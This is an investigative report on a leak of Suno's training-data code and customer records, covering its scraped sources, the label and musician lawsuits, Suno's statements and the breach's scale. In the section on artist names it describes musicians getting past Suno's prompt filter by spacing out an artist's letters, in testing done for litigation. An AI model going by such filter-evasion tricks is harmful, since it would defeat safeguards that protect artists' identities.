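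Universal and Sony learned how many audio files Suno collected by searching its training data, but the figure is blacked out in the public copy of UMG Recordings' *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026). The complaint says the companies found "millions" of their own recordings in the data. They asked to sue over 61,026 of them, which they called "only a small fraction" of their matches, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*.

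That still doesn't show whether the leaked list is complete. If "millions" means two million, those recordings would be about 30% of 6.75 million tracks, a believable share for two of the largest record companies, but if it means eight million, the list can't be complete. The blacked-out figure may still become public in court, where the first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

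### Jamendo and Genius

Suno may have obtained its Jamendo music from a research dataset, although most reports of the leak, including 404 Media's, describe Jamendo as one of the sites the company scraped. A research group in Barcelona released the dataset in 2019 for teaching programs to label music automatically. *The MTG-Jamendo Dataset for Automatic Music Tagging* (Bogdanov, Won and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of over 55,000 full tracks with 195 tags for genre, instrument, and mood or theme. The 3,726 hours listed in Suno's notes would average about four minutes per track across 55,000 tracks, which is a normal length for a song.

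Jamendo's full site is a much worse match. It hosts more than 500,000 tracks, according to Jamendo's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), so the average track would have to last 27 seconds. Suno probably downloaded the researchers' collection, which comes with tags and instructions for getting the audio, though it could have scraped about a tenth of the site and ended up with the same number of hours by chance.

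That would not make the copying permissible. A notice on the collection's page restricted its use to non-commercial research, and Jamendo's lawsuit against Suno concerned this same dataset. The leaked label supports Jamendo's claim, but no court has tested it. Jamendo withdrew the suit on 13 August without giving a reason and can sue again, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno*.

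The Genius label is harder to interpret. Suno's notes list 17,615 hours of "genius_hq", enough for roughly 310,000 songs, but Genius is a lyrics site and doesn't host recordings, although MusicRadar notes that Apple Music subscribers can play songs through it. Suno most likely took lyrics from Genius and matched them to audio from somewhere else, which would have given it the pairs of words and singing that its model needed. The "hq" may stand for high quality, but it's unclear whether that would refer to the sound or the lyrics. If the audio came from YouTube, YouTube's share of the collection is a little larger than the labels suggest.

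### Pond5 and Deezer

Pond5 says it holds 2.5 million music tracks, and 404 Media concluded that Suno had taken a substantial portion of them, according to Music Business Worldwide. At 3.4 minutes a track, 62,117 hours would be about 1.1 million tracks, or 44% of the library, which supports that conclusion. Stock music is often shorter than a pop song because people buy it for advertisements and short videos. At two minutes a track, Suno would have had about three quarters of the library.

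The amount from Deezer is much smaller, about 217,000 tracks if they are full songs or nearly 1.5 million if they are the 30-second samples that music services commonly let anyone play. Both services charge for access, and Suno told the court that it had respected paywalls. That statement would be easier to reconcile with saving free samples than with saving full songs.

The published parts of the code don't show how Suno got the audio, and 404 Media couldn't tell from the leaked files. Suno might have recorded it from paid accounts, saved free samples, or got it from someone who had collected it.

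### Proxies and the search for voices

Most of the published details about Suno's scraping methods concern YouTube. The code suggests that Suno sent its requests through proxies from Bright Data, a company that sells scraping tools and data.

A proxy forwards a request so that the website sees the proxy's internet address instead of the sender's. This helps anyone collecting files in bulk. A single computer saving one clip every ten seconds would need about 233 days to collect two million, and YouTube could easily notice and block it. With thousands of proxies, each address sends only a few requests and looks much more like an ordinary listener's. Many downloads can also run at once, so the work goes faster.

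A proxy only passes requests along, so Suno also needed a program to download audio from YouTube pages. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reports that Suno has since admitted in court to using YT-DLP, a free program for downloading video and audio, and that it had told the record companies about its YouTube downloads in May 2025. The claim that Suno took audio from YouTube therefore no longer depends on the hacker's files, though the leak is still the main public evidence that it scraped Deezer, Pond5 and Genius.

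Another part of the code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, which have singing but no instruments. 404 Media thought Suno was trying to isolate vocals. This makes technical sense because software that separates the voice from the instruments in a finished recording often leaves traces of drums or guitar behind, while an a cappella version gives a model a clean voice to learn from.

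It is less clear whose voices these would have been. On YouTube, "a cappella" can mean the original singer's vocal track with the backing removed, or a student choir's arrangement of the same song. Famous singers would have more reason to object to the first. None of the nine labels refers to a cappella music, so it is impossible to tell how many of these recordings Suno found or whether it kept them.

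### The podcast collection

Podcasts are easier to collect than songs. A podcast normally has an RSS feed, a public file that links to the audio of each episode, which podcast apps use to download them. Suno used the online service PodcastIndex to identify 420,000 podcasts with at least five half-hour episodes, and tried to download about a million hours of them.

These two figures are consistent. Five half-hour episodes from each of 420,000 podcasts come to 1.05 million hours, or about 120 years of listening. Many podcasts have far more than five episodes, and taking them all would have produced a much higher total, so Suno was probably aiming for about five per show.

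A million hours of podcasts would be more than two and a half times as much audio as all the music on the leaked list. But 404 Media reported only that Suno sought to download that much, and none of the nine datasets is labeled as podcasts. The download may have failed or stopped early, or Suno may have kept the podcasts in a separate collection. The Next Web described the target as a million hours of speech, which is probably accurate for most podcasts, although some also contain music.

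It is unclear why a music company wanted podcasts. Speech could teach a model how people pronounce words in many accents and languages, which would help it sing lyrics clearly. Suno probably did not intend to mix the podcasts with the songs, given the programmers' comment about filtering out non-music.

### Which models used the data

The comment about filtering follows a list of sources that the program would draw on, which includes all nine datasets except Pond5 and MuseScore. Suno's programmers evidently combined the datasets in different ways for different purposes, so the nine playing times show how much audio was in each dataset, not the mix used for any particular model.

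It is also uncertain how much of the inventory Suno used to train its models. In their proposed complaint, Universal and Sony describe four steps in Suno's training: copying recordings and the information attached to them, removing unwanted material, encoding the rest in a form the models can use, and training the models on it. The published comments concern the first two steps, but they don't show whether Suno's programmers counted the hours before or after removing unwanted material. If they counted before, Suno would have trained on fewer than 381,813 hours of music from these datasets, perhaps far fewer.

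Suno released several versions of its tool during the period the code appears to come from. According to its September filing, after the first test version it released v3 on 21 March 2024, v3.5 on 30 May and v4 on 19 November. Nothing published from the code links any of the datasets to any of these versions.

In the Munich case, GEMA gave v3.5 and v4 simple prompts containing the title, lyrics and style of six songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and got back recognisable versions of them. GEMA ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times and submitted the closest results, so the case is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a copy. Suno had taken all six songs from YouTube, which Simmons & Simmons list among the largely undisputed facts. At least some YouTube audio therefore went into the models behind v3.5 and v4, though the songs could have come from either YouTube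 dataset or from one that isn't on the list.

The leaked code doesn't cover anything Suno collected after 2024. Suno calls the code outdated, and its v6 models have since replaced all the earlier ones. Suno says it retrained the v6 models from scratch, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). The leaked files are about two years older than v6, so they can't be used to check this claim.

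## What Suno said about its training data

Suno did not deny taking music from the websites in 404 Media's report. Its spokesperson said that the models had learned from publicly available files, that Suno had already disclosed this, and that the exposed code was no longer in use. The spokesperson added that Suno doesn't use artist names as a category of training metadata, the descriptive text attached to each recording. These claims are all at least partly defensible, but Suno had not told the public which websites it used, and it has not explained how it got music from services that charge for access.

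### Publicly available files

In the statement quoted by Music Business Worldwide, Suno said its models learned from "publicly available music files and related metadata" on "third-party websites on the open Internet". This description fits most of the leaked list. Anyone can play a song on YouTube for free, and about 70% of the listed hours are under YouTube labels. Freesound and the International Music Score Library Project exist to share their files. If Suno got its Jamendo music from the research dataset, anyone could download that too.

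"Publicly available" material can still have restrictions on its use, though. YouTube's terms forbid unauthorized downloading, and the notice on the Jamendo dataset limited it to non-commercial research. Suno argues that fair use makes permission unnecessary, so from its point of view the phrase leaves out nothing important.

Music from Deezer and Pond5 is harder to describe as publicly available, because both services charge for access. Free samples would qualify, but full songs taken through paid accounts would not. If Suno took full songs, it would also be hard to defend what it told the court in 2024, that it respected paywalls.

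The quoted parts of the July statement don't repeat that assurance. The spokesperson may have been summarising, but Suno had a good reason to repeat it that day. Reporters were naming paid services among its sources, which raised an obvious question that one sentence about free samples would have answered.

### Whether Suno had already disclosed it

The spokesperson said Suno had already made the claim about public files "in public filings and disclosures", which is broadly true. Suno told the court in a public 2024 filing that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings from publicly available sources.

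Suno had been much less open about the details. Before the lawsuit, the record companies asked what Suno had trained on, and it replied that this was "confidential business information", according to UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026). Suno did not tell them about its YouTube downloads until May 2025, and did so privately.

Suno also asked the court to keep the size of its training set secret. AI Musicpreneur reports that Suno's chief technology officer, Georg Kucsko, declared that nobody had disclosed the number outside the litigation and that rivals could use it to benchmark their own systems. Matthew Lee, a journalist who runs Inner City Press, opposed the request. Kucsko's reason is an ordinary commercial one, but it fits poorly with Suno's claim that it had already disclosed everything.

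The public learned of the YouTube scraping before the leak, though not from Suno. In September 2025, ICMP, an international body of music publishers, gave Billboard datasets that it said showed Suno scraping YouTube, and the labels cite this in their complaint. From the leak, the public therefore mainly learned which other websites Suno had scraped and how much material it had taken.

### The California disclosure

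The spokesperson also pointed to a disclosure Suno had made under California's Assembly Bill 2013. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training datasets. Conventus Law notes that the law asks for "high-level" information without defining the term and contains no compliance mechanism.

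Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, posted on the company's help pages, is about a page long and much vaguer than the programmers' comments in the leaked code.

| | Leaked code | California disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Nine datasets, most labelled with the name of a website or service | Users' content and activity, licensed content, instrument samples; no website or partner named |
| Amount | 381,813 hours of audio | Over 100 million music files |
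| Method of collection | Proxies and searches on YouTube | Partnerships for licensed content; no tools named |
| Period | Apparently 2023 and 2024 | Since 2023, and continuing |
| Cleaning | Programmers planned to filter out non-music | Suno removes "junk or other low-quality data" |
| Copyright | Not mentioned in the published comments | Some material "may be subject to intellectual property protection" |

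The 100 million files are about 15 times the number of tracks on the leaked list, assuming each track is 3.4 minutes long. Songs made by Suno's own users probably account for much of the total, since Suno writes in the same paragraph that the volume of data is "consistent with the number of outputs" generated on its service. The difference therefore doesn't show that Suno scraped 15 times as much music as the list indicates.

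Suno's current disclosure does not support the July statement. The only publicly available material Suno lists there is instrument samples, which it uses for certain features and in a model that doesn't generate music. Suno does not mention public songs on third-party websites. It most likely rewrote the page in September, when its newest models, v6, replaced the older ones. The page has a note that it was edited, but no date. If the wording was the same in July, the spokesperson was citing a document that contradicted the statement.

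Suno has admitted in court that it built its earlier models partly on audio from YouTube, but its current California disclosure omits this. The law may not require Suno to disclose it for models it has retired. However, the page gives 2023 as the year Suno began collecting data, yet describes only the kinds of material it uses now.

### The retired code

Suno said the incident "primarily involved outdated source code that is no longer in use". There is no reason to doubt this, since the code seems to be two or three years old and software companies often rewrite their tools. The code's age matters for security because an intruder can learn less from old code about how to attack the current system.

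Replacing the scraper is a much weaker answer to the complaint about copying. If Suno needed permission, it infringed when it made the copies, regardless of which program it uses now. The labels say in their complaint that Suno infringed "the moment it copied" their recordings. Suno also did not say that it had deleted the audio, which it could have kept after it stopped using the scraper.

Suno described the code, not the music, as "no longer in use", and customers were still using models older than v6 when it made that statement. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Jason Isbell, David Lowery and two other musicians filed against Suno lists three of these models, v4.5 from May 2025, v5 from September 2025 and v5.5 from March 2026. The musicians believe that Suno trained or largely retrained each one on a dataset reflecting their work. The published parts of the code do not show whether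 the audio on the leaked list went into these versions.

Some of the copying may be too old for Suno to be held liable. US copyright owners have three years to sue, and Universal and Sony brought a second suit over further recordings on 18 September 2026. According to PayAuthors, Suno has pleaded that some of those claims are too late, and it could argue this about anything it copied before 18 September 2023. But many US courts count the three years from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. The labels say they identified these recordings only after they got access to Suno's training data, so the defence will probably not eliminate many of the claims.

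### Artist names

Suno told the press that it does "not use artist names as a category of training metadata", so that its models make new songs instead of copying existing artists. It calls this approach "Original Creation, By Design". Three weeks later, Shulman (2026) repeated the point in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* and added that Suno had "never allowed prompts for specific artists or copyrighted songs". According to Shulman, Suno replaces an artist's name in a prompt with a description of musical characteristics.

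The claim about metadata may well be true. In the Munich case over GEMA's repertoire, the description of Suno's training material lists titles, genres and lyrics but not artists' names, and none of the published comments from the leaked code mentions artists' names either. But the claim is narrow, because a model trained on a song's title and full lyrics can come close to that song without being given the singer's name, as GEMA showed. Names can also get into the training data through the lyrics, since some singers, such as Jason Derulo, sing their own names and a transcription program would write them down.

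Shulman's broader claim about prompts is hard to reconcile with the labels' tests. In their complaint, the labels describe entering the prompt "1954 rock and roll bill haley comets" with the lyrics of "Rock Around the Clock". Suno's tool returned a song whose first four lines were very similar to the original. Another prompt included "jerry lee lewis, sun studio". Suno may have had a filter that missed these names, but it evidently accepted some prompts naming artists.

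Isbell and the other musicians tested the filter more thoroughly. In many tests they typed only a name, and the tool accepted it. For some famous artists, they put spaces between the letters. When they typed Michael Jackson's name this way, the tool produced two songs, both titled "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a picture of a white glove. When they typed "taylor swift" normally, the tool said that Suno does not reference artists directly and offered styles such as "Pop" and "Country" instead.

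The musicians conclude that Suno must have paired artists' names with recordings during training. The titles and pictures are poor evidence for this, because Suno probably uses a language model to turn a short prompt into a title, lyrics and a description of the music, and any language model can associate Michael Jackson with a white glove. The voices are better evidence. The musicians say one output evoked Tom Waits's gravelly, half-growled singing, but a music model could produce something like that from a good written description of the voice, even if its training data didn't include his name.

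The musicians' lawyers acknowledge that they cannot fully determine Suno's training steps from public information. They allege "on information and belief" that Suno paired names with recordings, a phrase lawyers use when they expect to find the proof later. A file listing the text attached to each clip could show whether Suno did this, but 404 Media published nothing about one. One of the YouTube datasets is labelled "tagged", but nothing indicates what the tags contain.

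The musicians are suing under state laws that let people control the commercial use of their identity, and under an Illinois law protecting biometric data. Houghton (2026) reports in *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it* that Suno's spokesperson responded that the company wants to help people make original songs and does not exploit musicians' names. In November the expanded group of plaintiffs alleged that v6 has the same fault. According to Houghton, they typed the name of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and got trombone salsa with his name, including the accent, in the lyrics. If so, whatever program wrote the lyrics received his name, even if the program that made the music did not.

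### What Suno left undenied

In the published parts of its July statement, Suno didn't dispute any of the file names or hour counts, the use of Bright Data's proxies, or the attempt to download a million hours of podcasts. This proves little by itself, because a company in a lawsuit has good reasons not to discuss evidence with reporters. But Suno did rebut the suggestion that it imitates artists, so it was willing to contest claims it thought it could answer.

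In its October answer to the labels' second suit, Suno again admitted that it took training audio from YouTube, but denied that this was unlawful. In the statements quoted in the press, it has neither confirmed nor denied taking music from Deezer, Pond5 or Genius.

Music Business Worldwide's report on the leak quotes no response from YouTube, Deezer, Genius or Pond5. Jamendo is the only music service named in the code that is known to have sued Suno, and it did so before the leak. It sought at least €17.8 million, then withdrew the case in August.

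Deezer still has an obvious interest in the dispute, because it now has to detect songs made with a tool that Suno may have built using music taken from Deezer's catalogue. It says it tagged more than 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 and stopped recommending tracks made entirely by AI. According to PayAuthors, the labels' second suit cites a Deezer report that such tracks made up over half of daily new uploads in July 2026.

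YouTube's silence may matter most, because part of the case depends on the purpose of one of YouTube's technical measures. In its October answer, Suno denied the labels' account of what YouTube intended the measure to do. YouTube's engineers could presumably explain it better than either side.

### The rolling cipher

The measure is called the rolling cipher. The labels explain in their complaint that YouTube keeps two addresses for each video, one for the web page, which the user sees, and a hidden one for the file that plays within the page. YouTube encrypts the hidden address with a method that it changes from time to time, which makes it difficult for outside programs to find and save the file. The labels say that Suno used YT-DLP and a similar program, YT-DL, to get around the encryption and turn streams into permanent copies, a practice known as stream ripping.

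US copyright law forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. In September 2025 the labels asked the court for permission to add a claim under this rule. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels’ Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reports Suno's objection that the labels were conflating "accessing" songs with "copying" them. Suno argued that the rule covers controls on access but not controls on copying, and that YouTube gives everyone access for free. On this view, the rolling cipher only stops people from keeping songs they are already allowed to hear.

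This argument is serious because a browser also has to reach the file to play the song. Suno could say that its tools did what any listener's computer does and then saved the result. The labels answer that YouTube gives the public access to a stream but withholds access to the file. Who is right depends partly on how the cipher and the tools work, and partly on what "access" means.

On 18 August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV found the claim plausible and let the labels add it, but did not decide the point, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. He noted that the tools might reach the music through authorised means or might bypass YouTube's measure altogether, and wrote that a final answer "will require a developed factual record". Music Business Worldwide reports that two days later he let a similar claim by independent artists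 go forward for the same reason. In Sony's parallel case against Udio, another judge also wanted more facts before deciding whether YouTube's measures control access, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*.

A German court has gone further on the facts. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, the Munich court found on 31 July that Suno used works in training "including by downloading them through stream-ripping". The ruling is not final, and it doesn't settle whether the rolling cipher controls access under the US statute.

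The labels want the stream-ripping claim because it would still let them challenge how Suno obtained its music if the court decides that training on it is fair use. In a case that authors brought against the AI company Anthropic, a California judge called training on books "spectacularly" transformative, which strongly favours fair use, as Music Business Worldwide recounts. Anthropic nonetheless agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its downloading of pirated books, and the labels moved to add their stream-ripping claim weeks later. Their case differs from the authors' because the labels argue that Suno's songs compete with the recordings it trained on.

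### The possible damages

The labels are asking for statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work, plus up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. The last column below assumes one act for each recording.

| | Recordings | Maximum for copying | Maximum for circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suit | 560 | $84 million | $1.4 million |
| Expansion the judge refused | 61,026 | $9.15 billion | $152.6 million |
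| Second suit | 60,202 | $9.03 billion | $150.5 million |

The two pending suits together could in theory cost Suno about $9.1 billion for copying, well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued the company in June. Saylor refused to add the 61,026 recordings to the first suit because they would complicate and delay it, but he suggested a separate suit. The labels filed one a month later with a slightly shorter list, so his refusal hardly changed the sum at stake.

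An award near the maximum is unlikely. The $150,000 figure applies only to wilful infringement, and the ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 for each work. At $750 each, the 60,762 recordings in both suits would come to about $45.6 million, which Suno could afford. The size of any award therefore depends heavily on whether Suno acted wilfully. The labels quote Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in Suno, who described lawsuits from music companies as "the risk we had to underwrite". That shows that an investor expected lawsuits, not that Suno knew it was breaking the law. Suno could reply that it honestly believed in its fair use defence, and it has also pleaded innocent infringement.

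By the table's figures, if Suno won on fair use and only the circumvention claim remained, its maximum exposure in the two suits would fall from over $9 billion to about $152 million. That maximum would be higher if the court counted several acts of circumvention for each recording or if the labels added more recordings. The labels could add more because they say they found millions of their own recordings in the training data.

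### The leak and the lawsuits

Universal and Sony already knew more about Suno's training data than any journalist did, so they probably learned little they needed from the leaked code. Suno had admitted the YouTube downloads to them 14 months before 404 Media's report. In May 2026, the labels asked to sue over the recordings they had found with Audible Magic, an audio fingerprinting service that Suno also uses to check its customers' uploads.

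They filed their amended complaint on 25 August, six weeks after the leak became public, yet the part about YouTube cites the ICMP datasets and Suno's own written answers, not the leaked code. They had drafted most of the complaint the previous year, and it still gives Suno's value as about $500 million. They would have had little reason to add the code anyway, because an admission by Suno is easier to use in court than files from an anonymous hacker, who would be unlikely to testify about where they came from. PayAuthors' account of the second suit likewise traces the 60,202 recordings to the labels' search of the training data and does not mention the leak.

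In their complaint, Isbell and the other musicians quote Suno's statement about artist names from Variety's report on the leak and argue that the statement is misleading. They base this argument on their own tests of the product and on a general account of how such models learn.

The code could be more useful to people who have had no chance to question Suno under court rules, such as podcasters or musicians who sell through Pond5. It gives them reason to think Suno may have copied their work, though they would still have to prove it.

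The next big decision is a ruling on fair use in the first suit, which Saylor wrote "will likely resolve the predominant issue in this case". Both sides expect to ask him to rule without a trial. PayAuthors reports that on 30 October Suno asked him to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use. In its answer to the second suit, Suno accused the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music.

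### The v6 models

Suno launched v6 on 9 September, eight weeks after the leak became public. Shulman (2026) wrote in *Introducing v6* that Suno had developed the models with "industry partners, including Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe" and would retire the previous ones. The announcement doesn't describe the training data. ArtistDirect reports that Shulman separately confirmed that v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony, and that it combines licensed music with data on users' preferences.

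Suno did not link the change to the leak. Shulman did not mention the hack in the v6 announcement or in the August post about responsible practice. Suno also planned to replace the models before the public reports. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, notes that Suno had agreed in its November 2025 settlement with Warner to retire them. The leak may have made Suno more eager to sign other partners, since BMG announced its deal on 12 August and Suno announced its deal with Believe the day before v6 came out. But such negotiations usually take months, so they had probably begun before July.

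In its California disclosure, Suno lists its users' content, followed by "certain other licensed content". The word "other" implies that Suno also regards what users upload and create as licensed, presumably because they agree to its terms of service. News reports often shorten Suno's claim to say that it trained v6 only on licensed music, but whether that is accurate seems to depend on what counts as licensed.

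That matters for the second suit, in which Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell reports. Users' content probably includes songs they made with the older models. If v6 was trained on those songs, it learned indirectly from the recordings used to train the older models, even if Suno kept every Universal and Sony file out of the new training set. Suno also says in the disclosure that it uses synthetic (computer-generated) data, but doesn't say whether that includes music from its earlier models.

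## What Suno said about its customers' data

Suno is known to have commented on the customer records only in three short replies to reporters, all in July 2026. It called the information involved limited. That is fair for most customers, since the hacker seems to have got little more than their email addresses, but the records cover tens of millions of accounts. Suno also said the breach exposed nothing sensitive, which is hard to defend for the tens of thousands of purchases listed with a name and home address.

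### The statement of 15 July

When 404 Media first reported the hack, Suno's spokesperson described it as a "limited security incident" that happened in November. In the statement mxdwn quotes from Pitchfork, the company said it investigated immediately and "verified" that the incident mainly involved outdated source code and that "no sensitive personal information was compromised". Engadget put the last phrase directly under its headline, so it was the first thing many readers learned about the customer records.

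In another part of the statement, quoted by teiss, Suno cited the "limited nature of the customer information believed to be involved" to explain why it had not notified customers. So Suno accepted from the start that the hacker had probably reached some customer information. "Believed" is weaker than "verified", though this may only be a lawyer's caution.

Suno made the statement in July 2026, but some later articles misdate it. Varvaris presents it as what Suno said when the incident "initially occurred", and teiss gives a similar impression. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno had disclosed nothing publicly in November.

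### The Have I Been Pwned listing

Five days after Suno's first statement, Have I Been Pwned published a much more detailed picture of the customer records.

| Type of data | Whose data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | Most or all of the accounts in the dataset | 55,282,226 |
| Phone numbers | People who signed up with a phone number | Not published |
| Names, home addresses, purchase amounts, and card type, expiry date and last four digits | Customers in the Stripe purchase records | Tens of thousands of records |
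| Passwords and full card numbers | Not among the listed data types | None listed |

Have I Been Pwned's *Suno Data Breach* (2026) describes the Stripe records as a small portion of the data. Even 100,000 of them would equal less than 0.2% of the number of email addresses. News reports often did not make this clear. Interspace Music's *Suno Sued Over Data Breach Affecting 55.3 Million Users* lists names, home addresses and partial card details without mentioning that they came from a small part of the data, so a reader could easily conclude that the hacker had 55 million home addresses.

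The listing is good evidence that the records are genuine. Have I Been Pwned's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out five things the service usually checks:

- whether the company has acknowledged the breach
- whether someone simply copied the data from another source
- whether the data has the structure one would expect
- whether the attackers have shown how they got in
- whether the attackers have a record of real or faked leaks

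Suno had already acknowledged a breach, and one would expect a subscription business to have Stripe records. The evidence for how the hacker got in is much weaker. The listing does not explain which checks the service made in this case.

A dataset's structure can quickly raise doubts about it. *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims Verification and Carhartt* (Hunt, 2026) describes an example from August. Troy Hunt, who founded Have I Been Pwned, first checked which files the email addresses came from. The files followed the layout of a standard benchmark for retail databases, which is a reason to suspect test data.

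Have I Been Pwned marked Suno's dataset as verified. A listing alone would not show that the breach is real, because the service also lists some datasets that it could not verify or believes are fake. It labels those datasets, and includes them because they still contain real people's addresses.

### What the 55 million counts

The figure of 55,282,226 is the number of distinct email addresses, not people. Hunt explains in *Why Does Have I Been Pwned Contain "Fake" Email Addresses?* that a program searches the files for anything in the form of an email address. It looks for an @ sign with up to 64 characters before it and up to 255 after it, and a domain with a valid ending. It does not check whether the mailbox exists, so it also counts addresses that people made up to fill in forms.

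A person who opened accounts with three email addresses counts three times, but someone who signed up by phone may never have given Suno an address, and the count would leave them out. The number of people is probably somewhat below 55 million, but very unlikely to be a small fraction of that.

Suno reported over 100 million lifetime users in 2026, but some of them must have joined after the breach. The hacker may therefore have copied most of the customer list as it stood in November 2025.

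### Why the first figure was so much lower

The count is at least 55 times the hacker's figure, which 404 Media had reported as "hundreds of thousands" of customers. No published source explains the difference.

The hacker may have been describing only part of the data. The customers who confirmed their details to 404 Media had signed up by phone, so "hundreds of thousands" could refer to accounts with phone numbers. ellie.191 may also have given 404 Media a figure for a smaller file than the one Have I Been Pwned later obtained, or may never have counted the records. Deliberate understatement seems less likely, because hackers usually gain more by exaggerating.

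In *55M Impacted by Suno Data Breach* (Alger, 2026), Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock blames Suno for the jump, arguing that when the disclosed scope of a breach grows this fast, the company either rushed its investigation or could not see enough of its own systems. That inference would be reasonable if Suno had published the lower figure. But Suno had published no figure, so the jump shows only that the hacker's description was incomplete. Sehgal's criticism applies better to Suno's own word, "limited".

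### Racusen's reply and the outside audit

On 21 July, Racusen did not dispute the number of users affected, so Varvaris wrote that Suno had "confirmed the extent" of the breach. That goes too far, because a company may decline to dispute a number while it is still checking it or because its lawyers advise against discussing it. Still, Suno had a strong reason to object if the count was badly wrong, so the fact that it didn't is some evidence that the count is about right.

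Suno's wording changed after a customer sued it on 24 July. The spokesperson said the incident had primarily involved old code and "a limited amount of information associated with certain users". In the full reply that Interspace Music printed, Suno did not repeat its earlier claim that no sensitive personal information was compromised. It may have left the claim out because the contents of the Stripe records were now public, or because repeating it during a lawsuit would be risky.

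Suno first mentioned the outside audit in the same reply, but did not name the expert or give a date. An expert hired in November could have questioned Suno's conclusions long before the public knew of the breach, but if Suno hired one only in July, it had relied on its own investigation for eight months.

Suno does not appear to have published the result of the audit or any later statement about the records. As of 29 July it had never formally alerted its users, according to Complete Music Update.

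The audit could show what Suno knew in November. Counting the addresses in a stolen file is not difficult. In *1000 Data Breaches Later the Disclosure Lag Is Worse Than Ever*, Hunt (2026) calls extracting them and sending an early notification "very easy". But Hunt starts with the stolen files, while Suno may have had only its own logs, which do not always show everything an intruder copied. If Suno knew the hacker had tens of millions of addresses, it chose to call that limited. Otherwise, it should not have said it had "verified" what was involved.

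### Suno's wording and the data

Suno may well have "quickly contained" the incident in the sense of shutting the hacker out, but that would not have secured data the hacker had already copied. Have I Been Pwned obtained a copy about eight months later, so customers would have been wrong to read the phrase as meaning that their data was safe.

Suno's claim that the incident "primarily involved" old source code is harder to judge, because Suno did not explain how it was comparing the code with the customer records. The code may have been most of what the hacker took, or the part that worried Suno most. By the number of people affected, the incident mainly involved customer records.

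The phrase "a limited amount of information" is accurate for most individuals, since the dataset has only their email address and sometimes a phone number. But "certain users" suggests a small group, and the number of addresses in the dataset is more than half the number of users Suno has ever had.

Whether the hacker took anything "sensitive" depends on the definition. If the word means passwords, full card numbers or medical details, the published list supports Suno. CPO Magazine also called the data "not particularly sensitive". Have I Been Pwned did not give the Suno breach its label for sensitive breaches, which it uses when merely appearing in the data could harm someone, as with the infidelity site Ashley Madison. Because that label concerns the embarrassment of having an account, its absence is weak evidence about whether home addresses are sensitive. Most people would probably consider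 their name and home address, together with what they bought and part of their card details, sensitive enough to want to know that a stranger had them.

Suno's statement that it had no access to full card numbers fits the data best. Online shops commonly let a payment processor handle the full number and see only partial details like those in the leaked records. Suno later added that it does not collect bank account details. But in the published parts of its statements, Suno never mentioned that the data included partial card details and home addresses.

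### The risk to customers

The main danger is phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted company to get money or information. CPO Magazine notes that real purchase details make such messages more convincing. The leaked card details are not enough to charge a card, but they could help a criminal get the full number. A criminal with a Stripe record could write to a customer by name, mention what they paid Suno, warn that their card, identified by its last four digits, is about to expire, and link to a fake payment page that asks for the full number.

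CyberInsider also warns of account impersonation. A caller who knows someone's address and the last four digits of their card may be able to persuade another company's support staff that they are that person.

Customers whose records contain only an email address face a smaller risk. A criminal would know they had used Suno and could send them a fake bill or breach warning. The warning would be more believable because the breach is real, and customers who never received a genuine notice have nothing to compare it with.

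About 24% of the addresses had appeared in earlier breaches listed by Have I Been Pwned, according to Music Business Worldwide. For those people, the leak of the address itself changes little. Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs told Alger that people should assume much of their personal information is already compromised. That is a sensible precaution, but it understates what was new in this breach, since about 42 million of the addresses had not been in Have I Been Pwned before.

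Some of the published advice goes further than the exposed data warrants. The Have I Been Pwned page recommends changing any affected password, apparently as standard advice, although it doesn't list passwords among the data exposed in the Suno breach. Mozilla, which runs an alert service using data from Have I Been Pwned, says passwords were not exposed. It advises people to check their card statements and consider asking for a new card. Checking statements takes little effort, but replacing a card because someone has its last four digits is probably unnecessary. Paying customers would do better to distrust any message about a Suno payment and go to the company's site directly instead of following a link.

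Nobody appears to have reported misuse of the records. One of the customers' complaints, quoted by Complete Music Update, cites an "impending risk of fraud" rather than past fraud. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because phishing victims rarely learn where the criminal got their details. Suno's customers also had no reason to suspect the company for 232 days, from Have I Been Pwned's breach date to 404 Media's article. For comparison, Hunt complained about a 45-day delay after a breach at the fashion retailer Zara.

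The risk also depends on how many people have the data. Hunt described the Zara records as widely distributed and easy to get, but nobody has confirmed that Suno's were posted publicly. If only ellie.191 and a few others have copies, most customers may never receive a fraudulent message because of this breach.

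## Whether Suno had to tell its users

Suno probably had no duty under Massachusetts or California law to tell its customers about the breach. Each state lists the kinds of data that require a notice, and neither list includes email addresses, phone numbers or the last four digits of a card. European law covers many more kinds of data, so Suno probably had to report the breach to regulators there, even if it didn't have to notify each customer. It hasn't said whether it reported the breach to them.

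### The decision not to notify

In a July 2026 statement to 404 Media, quoted by Holt, Suno said it had decided that "individual notifications were not warranted under applicable privacy laws" because it believed the customer information involved was limited. Customers told 404 Media that Suno had never contacted them about a breach. A week after the first report, Suno still hadn't disclosed the incident on its own channels, according to teiss.

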